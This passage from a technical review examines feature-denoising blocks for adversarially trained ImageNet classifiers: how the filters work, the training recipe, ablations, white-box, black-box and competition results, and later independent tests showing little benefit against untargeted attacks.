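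Xie and colleagues also built a ResNet-152 with a denoising block after each of its 50 residual blocks. Comparing all positions in every block would take about 17 billion multiply-adds, more than the original network uses. To reduce this, they used a method from Wang and colleagues in which the map that supplies x_j first goes through 2×2 max pooling, while x_i keeps full resolution. Each position then has only a quarter as many others to compare with, which reduces the total to about 4.3 billion.

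Max pooling is an odd choice for a denoising filter because it keeps only the largest value in each group of four positions. A lone spike therefore replaces the rest of its group, and its share of the positions rises fourfold, while an object that already fills the group keeps the same share.

With the dot-product form, the block can reduce computation by calculating C first and then multiplying each position by it. The amount of computation then depends on the square of the number of channels instead of the square of the number of positions. In res2, which has 3,136 positions but only 256 channels, this takes about a twelfth of the computation. The released code uses this order in res2 and res3, and compares positions directly in res4 and res5, where channels outnumber positions. The Gaussian form can't use this order because it has to apply the exponential to each pair of positions before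 summing.

### What each filter can remove

How much of a perturbation a filter removes depends mainly on how the perturbation is spread over the map:

| Filter | One isolated false activation | False patch several positions wide | Same false pattern at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 mean | Falls to a ninth but spreads to nine positions | Survives, with blurred edges | Survives in full |
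| 3×3 median | Disappears | Survives, apart from its corners | Survives in full |
| 3×3 bilateral, Gaussian | Shrinks if its neighbours get enough weight | Mostly survives | Survives in full |
| Non-local, Gaussian | Shrinks if other positions get enough weight | Survives if its positions mainly weight one another | Survives in full |
| Non-local, dot product | Shrinks relative to the object unless very strong | Depends on its area and strength | Can grow relative to the object |

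Every filter can reduce some isolated false activations, but none reliably removes a false pattern that covers the whole map. Adding the same amount to a channel at every position shifts the output of the mean and median filters by that amount. In both Gaussian forms, the weights add up to one, so the added amount also comes through in full. But it can also change the weights, and so the average of the original features. A white-box attacker would therefore do best with perturbations that are broad in the feature maps or that imitate patterns already common in the image.

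Xie and colleagues identify feature noise by its location, but none of these filters has information about which regions are relevant. The non-local filters do not use location at all, so shuffling the input positions would only shuffle the output in the same way. If an attack produces a false wheel in the sky above a real car, the features of the real wheels reinforce the false one.

These limits apply to perturbations in the feature maps, but the attacker controls only the pixels. The layers before each block determine whether a small change in the image can produce a broad pattern in the feature maps, and those layers train together with the block.

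## What does end-to-end training teach the block to remove?

Xie and colleagues want each block to remove the part of the feature maps that the attack caused. But training only rewards correct answers on attacked images, without identifying that part, and a block can help the network answer correctly in ways other than denoising.

### A moving target with no clean reference

Xie and colleagues expect end-to-end training to teach the block to remove at least some of what they describe as data-dependent noise. At layer l, this noise is the feature perturbation, f_l(x+δ) − f_l(x). It depends on the image and on the weights, which determine how the layer responds to a perturbation and which perturbation the attacker chooses. The noise therefore changes as training updates the weights.

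Each training step has two parts:

$$\delta \approx \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16} L(\theta, x+\delta, t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

First, PGD looks for a perturbation that makes the network assign the image to a randomly chosen wrong class t. Then one step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, adjusts all the weights to make the correct class y more likely for the same attacked image. The clean image sets the allowed range of the attack, but the weight update doesn't use the clean image's feature maps.

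The gradient for the block's own weights shows what this means in practice. The block outputs z_i = x_i + W y_i at position i, where y_i is the filtered version of the features x_i. If g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to z_i, then, leaving out batch normalisation,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_i g_i\, y_i^{\top}$$

Training therefore strengthens a connection in W when the filtered channel is active at positions where more output would lower the loss. If extra activity in a channel that detects wheels makes "car" more likely, training will increase that activity even if the clean feature map did not contain it. Liao and colleagues' denoiser was similarly unconstrained and learned to add perturbations of its own.

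The attacker also computes gradients through all the blocks. Once a block suppresses one kind of perturbation, PGD gains less from it and produces other kinds instead, so the blocks train against the perturbations they don't yet suppress.

The full recipe was the same with and without denoising blocks:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack | PGD, 30 steps of size 1, ε = 16 |
| Target | A wrong class chosen at random |
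| Starting point | The clean image in 20% of batches, a random point in the allowed range in 80% |
| Training images | Attacked images only |
| Batch | 4,096 images, 32 on each of 128 GPUs |
| Length | 110 passes through ImageNet |
| Learning rate | Divided by 10 after 35, 70 and 95 passes |
| Label smoothing | 0.1, so the correct class has a target probability of about 0.9 |

Training consists of about 34,000 weight updates on a total of 141 million attacked images. Because 30 attack steps precede each update, it takes roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. A ResNet-152 without denoising blocks took 52 hours to train.

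### Why the training set has no clean images

Leaving clean images out of training makes the network much more robust. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) used the same recipe to train a ResNet-152 without denoising blocks and tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD. The network was 39.2% accurate when trained only on attacked images, compared with 20.9% when trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

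They traced the difference to batch normalisation, which takes each channel's average and variance from a batch of images. In res3, attacked images had larger averages and variances than clean ones, so statistics from a mixed batch suited neither kind. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports clearly different statistics for the two. When Xie and Yuille kept separate statistics for clean and attacked images, the network trained on both and still reached 38.3%. The problem was specific to large perturbations, and mixing in clean images did no such damage at ε = 8.

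The larger averages and variances of the activations are among the few numbers that support Xie and colleagues' pictures of noisy feature maps, but they don't show whether the extra activity is in irrelevant regions.

### Losses that do use a clean reference

Other defences use the clean result as a training target. Adversarial logit pairing, from 2018, adds a penalty when the logits for an attacked image differ from those for its clean version. Xie and colleagues interpret this as denoising the logits, with the clean logits as the noise-free reference. In Xie and Yuille's tests, the effect of logit pairing depended on the normalisation. It raised accuracy slightly, from 20.9% to 23.0%, with ordinary batch normalisation, but lowered it from 38.3% to 35.3% when clean and attacked images had separate normalisation statistics.

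Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, applied the idea to hidden layers, which makes their method the closest counterpart to feature denoising. They inserted small denoising autoencoders between layers and trained them jointly with the classifier. One term of the loss compares the denoised activations of the attacked image with the activations of the clean one:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \left\| r\big(f_l(x+\delta) + n\big) - f_l(x) \right\|_2^2$$

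Here r is the autoencoder and n is Gaussian noise added during training. On handwritten digits attacked with single-step FGSM, accuracy was 97.97% with this term and 96.46% without it. Plain adversarial training reached 96.36%, so the autoencoders added almost nothing to accuracy without a clean target in the loss.

The evidence is weak, though, because the attack was easy and the baselines were poor. Lamb and colleagues found that a different activation function raised plain adversarial training to 99.2%, a larger gain than denoising gave. The clean target f_l(x) also changes in this method, because it comes from the network being trained. Only a frozen classifier, like the one Liao and colleagues used, provides a fixed reference.

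### Removing parts of the block

Xie and colleagues tested the parts of the block by training a ResNet-152 with four non-local Gaussian blocks and leaving out one part at a time:

| Version of the block | Accuracy, 10 attack steps | Accuracy, 100 attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.7% | 45.5% |
| Without the 1×1 convolution | 52.1% | 36.8% |
| Without the skip connection | Training failed | Training failed |

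Without the 1×1 convolution, the block adds the filtered features to the originals at full strength. It still filters the features, but accuracy against a 10-step attack is slightly below the 52.5% of a ResNet-152 with no blocks. Xie and colleagues conclude that denoising alone is not enough and that the network must combine filtered and original features properly.

The failure without the skip connection is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues report that training became unstable and the loss did not decrease, and they suspect that useful signal was lost. A simpler cause may be the learned factor after the 1×1 convolution, which starts at zero in the released code, so a block without a skip connection would initially output only zeros. Xie and colleagues don't mention whether they used a different starting value for this test.

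If W multiplies by a single number w, a positive w strengthens the features that the filter keeps, which are those that similar positions have in common, as denoising requires. A negative w weakens them. With w = −0.5, the common features shrink by half while everything the filter removed stays the same size.

Training can produce negative values. In *Nonlocal Neural Networks, Nonlocal Diffusion and Nonlocal Modeling*, Tao, Du and colleagues (2018) added one to three non-local blocks to a 20-layer ResNet and trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images. They computed the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the blocks' combined weight matrix, which corresponds to W. Most were negative, including the largest in magnitude. Tao and colleagues conclude that the blocks damp the features while capturing relationships between distant positions. Adding two blocks reduced the error rate slightly, from 8.19%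 to 7.83%, so the network could classify better even with the damping.

These blocks, which have almost the same form as Xie and colleagues', learned to subtract features when there was no attack to remove. Adversarial training might give W the opposite sign. Xie and colleagues report no analysis of W, although its eigenvalues would show whether their blocks mainly reinforce common features or subtract them.

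### Training on clean images

Xie and colleagues also trained the same architectures without any attacks and tested them on clean ImageNet photographs:

| Network, trained on clean images | Accuracy compared with first ResNet-152 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152, first run | 78.91% |
| ResNet-152, second and third runs | +0.05 and −0.04 |
| Four extra residual blocks | +0.13 |
| Four blocks with only a 1×1 convolution | +0.15 |
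| Four mean-filter blocks | +0.01 |
| Four median-filter blocks | −0.12 |
| Four bilateral blocks, Gaussian | +0.15 |
| Four non-local blocks, Gaussian | +0.17 |

None of these differences is meaningful, because each accuracy, measured on 50,000 test images, has a sampling error of about 0.18 points. Under attack, however, every kind of filter outperformed both the extra residual blocks and the blocks with only a 1×1 convolution. Xie and colleagues infer that the filters reduce feature noise, which they think appears only when the network classifies attacked images.

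The table doesn't establish this, though the inference is reasonable. Ordinary residual blocks also made no difference to clean accuracy, but that doesn't show that they act on adversarial noise. A ResNet-152 may be so deep that adding four blocks of any kind barely changes its clean accuracy. In a ResNet-50, non-local blocks improved clean accuracy by 0.7 points without adversarial training.

A stronger objection comes from the adversarially trained networks. If the blocks removed only what an attacker had added, they should do little for a clean image. In fact they helped almost as much on clean images as on attacked ones:

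| Adversarially trained network | Clean images | 2,000 attack steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 39.2% | 23.1 |
| With non-local blocks | 65.3% | 42.6% | 22.7 |

The blocks added about three points in both columns and barely changed how much accuracy the attack destroys, so their benefit is not confined to removing noise from the image being classified. This doesn't rule out denoising. Both networks trained only on attacked images, and if the blocks suppressed noise during that training, the other layers could have learned better features for all images.

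### Wider context or a better fit

Non-local blocks may instead help because they combine information from the whole image. Wang and colleagues designed them for this purpose, and found that they improved video classification, object detection and pose estimation on clean data. Their results hardly depended on how the block computed similarity, which they took as evidence that the improvement came from access to distant positions. Xie and colleagues likewise found little difference between the Gaussian and dot-product forms.

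Context can't explain all of the results, because 3×3 mean filters also helped against white-box attacks. These filters helped more than the extra residual blocks did, even though they reach only one position in each direction, no further than the 3×3 convolutions in those blocks. Context better explains the black-box results, where only the non-local filters clearly outperformed a 1×1 convolution alone.

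Underfitting is a more general alternative explanation. Attacked images are harder to learn than clean ones, so a network that is large enough for ordinary training may be too small for adversarial training. Any useful addition to the network would then improve robustness without improving ordinary training. Xie and Yuille found this pattern when they added only more residual blocks. Going from ResNet-152 to ResNet-338 raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 points with adversarial training, but raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points with ordinary training. In adversarial training, depth also improved accuracy on clean images, by 6.1 points between ResNet-152 and ResNet-638.

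Extra depth therefore produces the same combination of results as denoising blocks without a filter, which undermines the clean-training comparison as evidence for denoising. But it doesn't explain why filters are such an efficient addition. Four non-local blocks gained 3.4 points, more than 186 extra layers did, and even filters with no parameters of their own helped more than ordinary residual blocks. Xie and colleagues' suggestion that the blocks may be better suited to modelling attacked images is compatible with both explanations.

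A more direct test would measure the relative feature perturbation, E_l, just before and after each block. Noise levels are hard to compare between networks, as Xie and colleagues say, but this test would compare them within a single network. Repeating the measurement with random noise instead of an attack would show whether the block treats the two differently.

### What adversarial training removes without a filter

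Adversarial training also makes networks without denoising blocks more robust, so ordinary layers must learn to suppress perturbations too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) developed a theory of how this happens in *Feature Purification*. In their model, each input is noise plus a sum of a few patterns, about k of them, from a large dictionary of d orthogonal patterns M_1, …, M_d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the active patterns' strengths, where pattern j has weight w*_j.

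They proved that when a two-layer ReLU network trains on clean inputs, many of its neurons end up with weights of roughly this form:

$$w_i \approx M_j + c\,\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \ne j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'}$$

where c is a constant. The first term is a single pattern, which is what the neuron should detect. The second is a faint trace of all the other patterns, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. It accumulates because gradient descent keeps adding whatever correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all the patterns always does.

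The mixture has almost no effect on ordinary inputs because so few patterns are active at once. Its response is at most (k/d)‖x‖, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A perturbation of the same length that contains a little of every pattern gets a response of about (k/√d)‖δ‖, which is √d times as large, or 100 times with d = 10,000 patterns. As in the attack on a single filter, the response is larger because many small changes all push the output in one direction.

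The network learns to remove the mixture only when it trains on attacked inputs. In this setting, a network trained on clean inputs classifies almost every clean input correctly but fails on almost every attacked one, even with unlimited data. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that further training on single-step attacks makes it robust to every perturbation up to a certain size, while its weights change only slightly. The robust network can also use its biases to suppress weak responses. A neuron that computes ReLU(M_jᵀx − b) outputs zero unless M_jᵀx exceeds b, which is a simple form of denoising with no added filter.

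The proofs cover only two-layer networks and this kind of artificial data, but experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with them. In a ResNet-34, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42%, while most neurons' weights stayed close in direction to those from clean training.

If the theory carries over to larger networks, much of the removal happens before the denoising block, because purified early layers amplify the perturbation less. This fits the results for ResNet-152, which achieved 39.2% accuracy without blocks, most of the 42.6% it achieved with them. It also makes pictures of an adversarially trained network's feature maps hard to interpret, since training has changed both the filter's input and its output.

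Adversarial training may also make perturbations harder for the filter to separate from the signal. Allen-Zhu and Li found that perturbations against a clean-trained ResNet-34 were dense and unstructured, while those against an adversarially trained one resembled parts of real images. But Crawford and colleagues found that more than a third of the successful attacks on their adversarially trained network at ε = 8 exploited quirks of that network alone.

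### Signal lost along with the noise

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, purification barely reduces accuracy on clean inputs. On ImageNet, however, adversarial training reduced a ResNet-152's clean accuracy from 78.9% to 62.3%. Xie and Yuille traced almost two thirds of this loss to batch normalisation settings that suited attacked images. When they kept the adversarially trained network's convolutional filters and retrained only the batch normalisation on clean images, clean accuracy rose to 73%. The remaining loss of about six points may reflect useful features that the filters no longer extract.

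In the reverse experiment, a network with convolutional filters from clean training and batch normalisation retrained on attacked images had 0% accuracy under attack. Robustness therefore depends on the filters, and rescaling noisy activations cannot produce it.

A denoising block could discard further information. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes Xie and colleagues' block as reducing noise while preserving meaningful signals. But in *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) compared first-layer feature maps from six small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of which had denoising layers after its first two convolutions. That network's maps had noticeably low contrast, which they interpret as suppression of both signal and noise.

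The observation rests on a single figure, and Lin and colleagues measured neither signal nor noise. Low contrast doesn't necessarily mean that information is lost, because later layers can amplify faint activations as long as signal and noise remain distinguishable. The paper also doesn't state whether the network with denoising layers was trained on attacked images. Its accuracy results can't settle the matter because they seem inconsistent. An undefended network is listed with about 86% accuracy under AutoAttack but 0.12% under APGD, a type of attack that AutoAttack includes.

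Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, provide better evidence that smoother feature maps can come at a cost. They wanted clearer pictures of which pixels influence a network's decision, so they added a single block with a fixed Gaussian blur, a 1×1 convolution and a skip connection near the start of each network. They trained the networks adversarially with and without it:

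| Dataset | Clean accuracy without block | With block | Robust accuracy without block | With block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 79.9% | 80.3% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 70.8% | 66.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

The example feature maps look smoother with the block, but robust accuracy hardly changed, so a cleaner-looking feature map is a poor guide to robustness. On ImageNette, the block raised accuracy by 1.3 points under attack and lowered it by 4.2 points on clean images. Xie and colleagues' non-local blocks raised clean accuracy, so a loss of signal is not inevitable. The networks and filters differ too much to tell which difference was responsible.

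## Do denoising blocks make networks more robust?

Denoising blocks raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs by about three percentage points when the attacker targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. In an independent test at ε = 16, where any wrong class counted as a success for the attacker, networks had little robustness with or without the blocks, and there was no clear difference between the two. Against black-box attacks, blocks with non-local filters helped, but blocks with local filters did no better than a 1×1 convolution alone.

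### White-box attacks with random targets

Xie and colleagues attacked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with PGD at ε = 16, targeting a random wrong class for each image. Each attack started from a random point in the allowed range and ran for 10 to 2,000 steps. They also tried FGSM, its iterative version and a version with momentum, but PGD was the strongest.

| Network | Clean images | 10 attack steps | 2,000 attack steps |
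|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 with logit pairing (earlier best) | – | 27.9% | – |
| ResNet-101, adversarially trained | – | 49.7% | – |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| The same with four non-local blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The blocks added 3.2 points at 10 steps and 3.4 points at 2,000. With 50,000 images, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.3 points, so the choice of test images can't explain the gains. Chance differences between training runs could account for a little of them, since Xie and colleagues report no repeated runs of adversarial training.

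The gain also did not depend on how long the attack ran. Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 2,000 lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for the ordinary network and 13.1 for the network with blocks. If the blocks had only slowed the attack, their advantage should have shrunk as the attacker took more steps.

### How much the training contributed

In their abstract, Xie and colleagues compare their 55.7% accuracy with the 27.9% that *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported for the same kind of attack. The denoising blocks account for only 3.2 of the 27.8 points of improvement, since their ResNet-152 reached 52.5% without them. The rest comes from the training recipe and the larger network, and Xie and colleagues credit their strong results partly to a successful implementation of adversarial training.

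The 27.9% baseline was itself doubtful. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released network with up to 1,000 steps of PGD at ε = 16. Accuracy fell to 0.6% with random targets and 0.1% without a target, and the targeted attack produced the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. The original evaluation code used 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. Plots of the loss around some test images showed a bumpier surface than in an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps to find the adversarial images.

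The developers of logit pairing accepted this result but said the 27.9% came from other networks, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues had therefore shown that the released network was not robust, but the 27.9% remained unconfirmed. Xie and colleagues' networks did much better under a longer attack of the same type, keeping about 40% accuracy after 2,000 steps.

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" had also reported only 1.5% accuracy on ImageNet for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and concluded that the method did not scale to a dataset that large. Xie and colleagues' baseline shows that it can, at least against attacks with randomly chosen targets. This may be the more important result of their paper, although the title and most of the discussion are about denoising.

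### Comparing the filters with other additions

Adding four denoising blocks to a network also adds parameters, which alone might make it more robust. To test this, Xie and colleagues trained one ResNet-152 with four extra residual blocks and another with four "null" blocks, which keep the 1×1 convolution and skip connection of a denoising block but have no filter. The null blocks have as many parameters as blocks with a mean filter, a median filter or the dot-product form of non-local means.

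Under random-target attacks of up to 100 steps, every type of denoising block did better than the null blocks and the extra residual blocks. The filters must therefore account for part of the gain, since the number of parameters can't explain all of it. The Gaussian form of non-local means did best, slightly ahead of the dot-product form.

The comparison does not show whether denoising blocks make networks more robust by removing noise. Xie and colleagues published it only as curves, and they did not repeat it with 2,000 attack steps or with untargeted attacks.

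### Black-box attacks

For the black-box tests, Xie and colleagues used the five best attack programs from a 2017 competition. They allowed ε = 32, twice the limit in training, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly.

| Network | Images that survive all five attacks |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2017 defence contest | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 43.1% |
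| With four null blocks | 44.1% |
| With four mean, median or bilateral blocks | 43.6% to 44.4% |
| With four non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2% |
| With four non-local blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| With a non-local block after every residual block | 49.5% |

The 2017 winner, Liao and colleagues' denoiser, failed mainly because of two of the five attacks. Without those two, it would have scored 13.4%.

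The dot-product block has the same parameters as the null block, so the 2.1-point difference between them is the cleanest estimate of what non-local filtering adds. Mean, median and bilateral filters made no clear difference here, although they had helped against white-box attacks. This fits the idea that non-local blocks help by providing wider context.

Putting a denoising block after each of the 50 residual blocks gave the best result, 6.4 points above the baseline. Xie and colleagues did not train a network with 50 null blocks, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the filters rather than the 50 additional convolutions.

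### The 2018 competition

Xie and colleagues then entered the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). The organisers ran every defence against 48 attack programs on a secret set of images similar to ImageNet. As before, ε was 32, and an image counted as correct only if the defence classified it correctly under every attack. The entry based on feature denoising won with 50.6% accuracy. The runner-up had 40.8%, and all the other teams were below 10%.

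The attackers had little computing time. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won both attack tracks, report in *CAAD 2018* that a program had to process 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds on a single GPU. This left time for only seven gradient steps in an attack on eight networks together.

Sharma and colleagues got around the limit in the untargeted track with a neural network that turns a photograph into an attacked image in a single pass. The network was fully trained before the contest, at ε = 16, so they doubled its perturbations. In their tests on 1,000 images, it fooled the 2017 winner every time, while a seven-step attack on eight networks succeeded 69.9% of the time. The 48 programs presumably included this attack, so 50.6% was a strong result for a black-box contest.

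The contest win is weaker evidence for the blocks themselves. The winning network was a ResNeXt-101, a variant of the ResNet design, with a denoising block after every residual block. Xie and colleagues report no version of it without the blocks, and the runner-up may have differed in many other ways. The attackers also couldn't compute gradients through the winning network, so the contest measured how well attacks on other networks transferred to it.

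Robustness to transferred attacks did not go together with robustness to white-box attacks. In Xie and colleagues' white-box test, the winning network had 56.0% accuracy after 10 attack steps and 40.4% after 100, while the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks had 55.7% and 45.5%. The two networks had slightly different training settings, which may explain part of the gap.

### An independent test with untargeted attacks

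Qin and colleagues tested the published ResNet-152 networks in 2019 while evaluating their own training method. Their untargeted attack raised the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one, and could switch to a different wrong class partway through. It ran for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points, and counted as successful if any of the 20 runs succeeded. This totals 4,000 gradient steps per image, twice as many as in Xie and colleagues' longest attack.

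They also ran an attack with random targets and reported how often the network predicted the target class. For ε = 4, they trained new versions of both networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16, published, without blocks | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| ε = 16, published, with blocks | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| ε = 4, retrained, without blocks | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
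| ε = 4, retrained, with blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

At ε = 16, the untargeted attack fooled both networks on more than 92% of the images. The network with denoising blocks was 1.2 points better at ε = 16 and 0.8 points worse at ε = 4.

Qin and colleagues used only the first 1,000 test images because the attack takes so much computation. If two networks have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on separate samples of n images, the standard error of the difference is

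$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

This gives 1.1 points at ε = 16 and 2.2 points at ε = 4, so the 95% range for the effect of the blocks is about −1.0 to +3.4 points at ε = 16 and −5.1 to +3.5 points at ε = 4. Both ranges include zero and, at their upper ends, the 3.4 points that Xie and colleagues found with random targets. The test therefore provides no good evidence that the blocks help against untargeted attacks, though it doesn't show that they are useless.

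The formula is for separate samples, but both networks were tested on the same images, so it probably overstates the uncertainty. At ε = 16, the network with blocks classified 75 images correctly and the one without classified 63. The improvement would be convincing if the 75 included all of the 63, but it could easily be chance if the two groups hardly overlapped. Qin and colleagues do not report the overlap. Even by this formula, a gap of 1.2 points would have been twice its standard error with about 3,600 images.

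The results at ε = 4 are also limited because they come from networks that Qin and colleagues trained themselves. These networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and the blocks might need different settings at ε = 4 because Xie and colleagues developed them for ε = 16. But the blocks' advantage on clean images also nearly disappeared, falling from 2.7 points to 0.5. With so few images, that could be chance too. It would also fit the idea that the blocks mainly help a network fit very difficult training images, because images attacked at ε = 4 are less difficult than those attacked at ε = 16.

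Changing the training loss made a much larger difference at ε = 4. Qin and colleagues' own method penalises a network when its loss near a training image departs from a straight-line prediction. It reached 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, 7.3 points more than adversarial training, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36. It had no such advantage at ε = 16, where its accuracy was 6.1%.

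### Why random targets make an easier test

Suppose an attacker can push an image into exactly one of the 999 wrong classes. An untargeted attack can find that class, so the image counts as a failure of the defence. A randomly chosen target has only a 1 in 999 chance of being that class. With any other target, the network will usually still classify the image correctly, though the attack may happen to cause a different error on the way to its target.

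Qin and colleagues chose the target classes at random, so the targeted attack's success rate also estimates the share of wrong classes it can reach from a typical image. At ε = 16, the rate was 38% to 40%, so the attack could reach about 380 to 400 of the 999 wrong classes on average. At ε = 4, the rate was 0.4% or 0.5%, which is only four or five classes. Yet those few classes were enough for the untargeted attack to lower accuracy from about 69% to 39%. ImageNet has many classes that resemble one another, so a small perturbation can often move an image into a similar class.

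Xie and colleagues used random targets because that was the usual protocol for white-box attacks on ImageNet. Random targets are a harder and more convincing test of an attack's power, but as Engstrom and colleagues point out, they are an easier and less convincing test of a defence. A network that resists only targeted attacks is less secure than one that resists untargeted attacks, because a real attacker may not care which mistake the network makes.

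Xie and colleagues also used random targets in the attacks they trained against, rather than the untargeted attacks of Mądry and colleagues, so the training rarely included the mistakes that are easiest to cause. Engstrom and colleagues criticised logit pairing for the same choice. Networks trained against untargeted attacks might have done better in Qin and colleagues' test, with or without denoising blocks.

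Whether a network should have to withstand ε = 16 is also debatable. Qin and colleagues suspect that this limit is too large for a test that assumes imperceptible changes, because some perturbations were visible in the attacked images they inspected. In a photograph of a bobsled, for example, the attack removed the kerb beside the track and drew faint shapes on the white background. If they are right, accuracies of 6% to 8% are less alarming, but the objection applies equally to the random-target results, which used the same limit.

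### Whether the gradients mislead the attack

Many earlier defences appeared robust only because of gradient masking. Xie and colleagues argue that theirs is different because its filters are differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through the denoising blocks and fit the perturbation to them. They also observed that the attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which suggests that it had nearly converged.

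Both points count in favour of the networks, but neither rules out a better attack. Logit pairing also left the network fully differentiable, yet its loss surface still slowed PGD. When an attack levels off, it has stopped improving with one loss function and one starting point per image. Restarting from other points or using another loss might still find more adversarial images.

Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of target is a bigger problem than masking. Their attack with random targets used a different loss, a different optimiser and 20 restarts, but reached the target for only 38% of images on the network with blocks. This is compatible with the 42.6% accuracy that Xie and colleagues reported, which leaves 57.4% of images misclassified as the target or as something else. Accuracy fell below 10% only when the attacker was free to choose the class.

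Denoising blocks make it slightly harder for a white-box attacker to steer a network towards a randomly chosen class. Xie and colleagues make the broader claim that the blocks "make it more difficult to fool networks", but this has no clear support when the attacker will accept any error.

### Later tests of the published networks

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared the published ResNet-152 with denoising blocks against seven other ImageNet models. Under untargeted white-box attacks of up to 20 steps, the ResNet-152 was the most robust of the eight, but the competition was weak. One of the other models had no defence, another used logit pairing, and several compressed or randomly resized the image, defences that earlier attacks had broken. The benchmark included an Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training, but not the adversarially trained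 ResNet-152 without blocks, so it can't isolate the effect of the blocks. Dong and colleagues cite the result as evidence for adversarial training, not for denoising.

Some black-box attacks repeatedly query a network and use its outputs to improve the perturbation. In most tests with these attacks, the two defences that add randomness did better than the denoising network. Random outputs make it hard for the attacker to tell whether a change has helped, so this advantage may be weak evidence of how close the nearest adversarial image is.

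*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) later tested the published denoising network against transferred attacks. The untargeted perturbations were computed on four ordinary networks together, with ε = 16 and 400 steps. The denoising network misclassified 44.1% to 45.7% of the attacked images, depending on the attack. A much smaller ResNet-50, adversarially trained at ε = 4, misclassified 32.4% to 37.7%.

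The denoising network's poor figures count every wrong answer, including mistakes it would have made without an attack. It misclassifies about 35% of clean ImageNet photographs, although the share may be different for the images in this test. Much of the gap between the two networks could therefore reflect their difference in accuracy on clean images. The new method, which made attacks far more effective against undefended networks, raised the denoising network's error rate by no more than one point. Transferred perturbations seem to do limited damage to either network, which fits the competition result.

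Xie and colleagues' networks appear to have no published AutoAttack result. The *RobustBench* leaderboard limits ImageNet perturbations to ε = 4, whereas these networks were trained for ε = 16. AutoAttack isn't restricted to a random target, so its result at ε = 16 would probably be much closer to Qin and colleagues' 7.5% than to 42.6%.

### ImageNet robustness today

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen a lot since 2019, mostly with other architectures. The table shows results under AutoAttack at ε = 4. The last row comes from *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust and ordinary models. The other rows come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which used 1,000 validation images.

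| Model and year | Type | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2, 2020 | Convolutional | 70.5% | 40.0% |
| XCiT-L12, 2022 | Transformer | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem, 2023 | Convolutional | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B, 2024 | Transformer | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse, 2024 | Transformer | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The highest robust accuracy in *VanillaBench* is about 64%. The retrained denoising network reached 38.9% at the same perturbation limit, but under a different attack. AutoAttack is usually a harder test than PGD, and the models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were 2 to 6 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD.

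None of the models in the table uses Xie and colleagues' denoising blocks, but the transformers contain self-attention, which is almost the same calculation as a non-local block in its Gaussian form. This similarity doesn't show that denoising makes the transformers robust, because they also differ from the older ResNets in size, training and many design details. The ConvNeXt model has no self-attention and is about as robust as the Swin-B, which has nearly twice as many parameters.

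MeanSparse, however, alters the feature maps. It is added to a network after adversarial training and suppresses small deviations of each channel's activations from their mean. Some of the most robust ImageNet models therefore still remove part of the features, but they use a different rule from denoising blocks to choose what to remove.

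## What have later methods tried to remove instead?

Xie and colleagues' filters average activations over the positions in a feature map. Most later methods change whole channels or individual values instead, and each is based on a different idea of what an attack adds. Nearly all are small modules inside a network that is then adversarially trained. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8.

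### Whole channels

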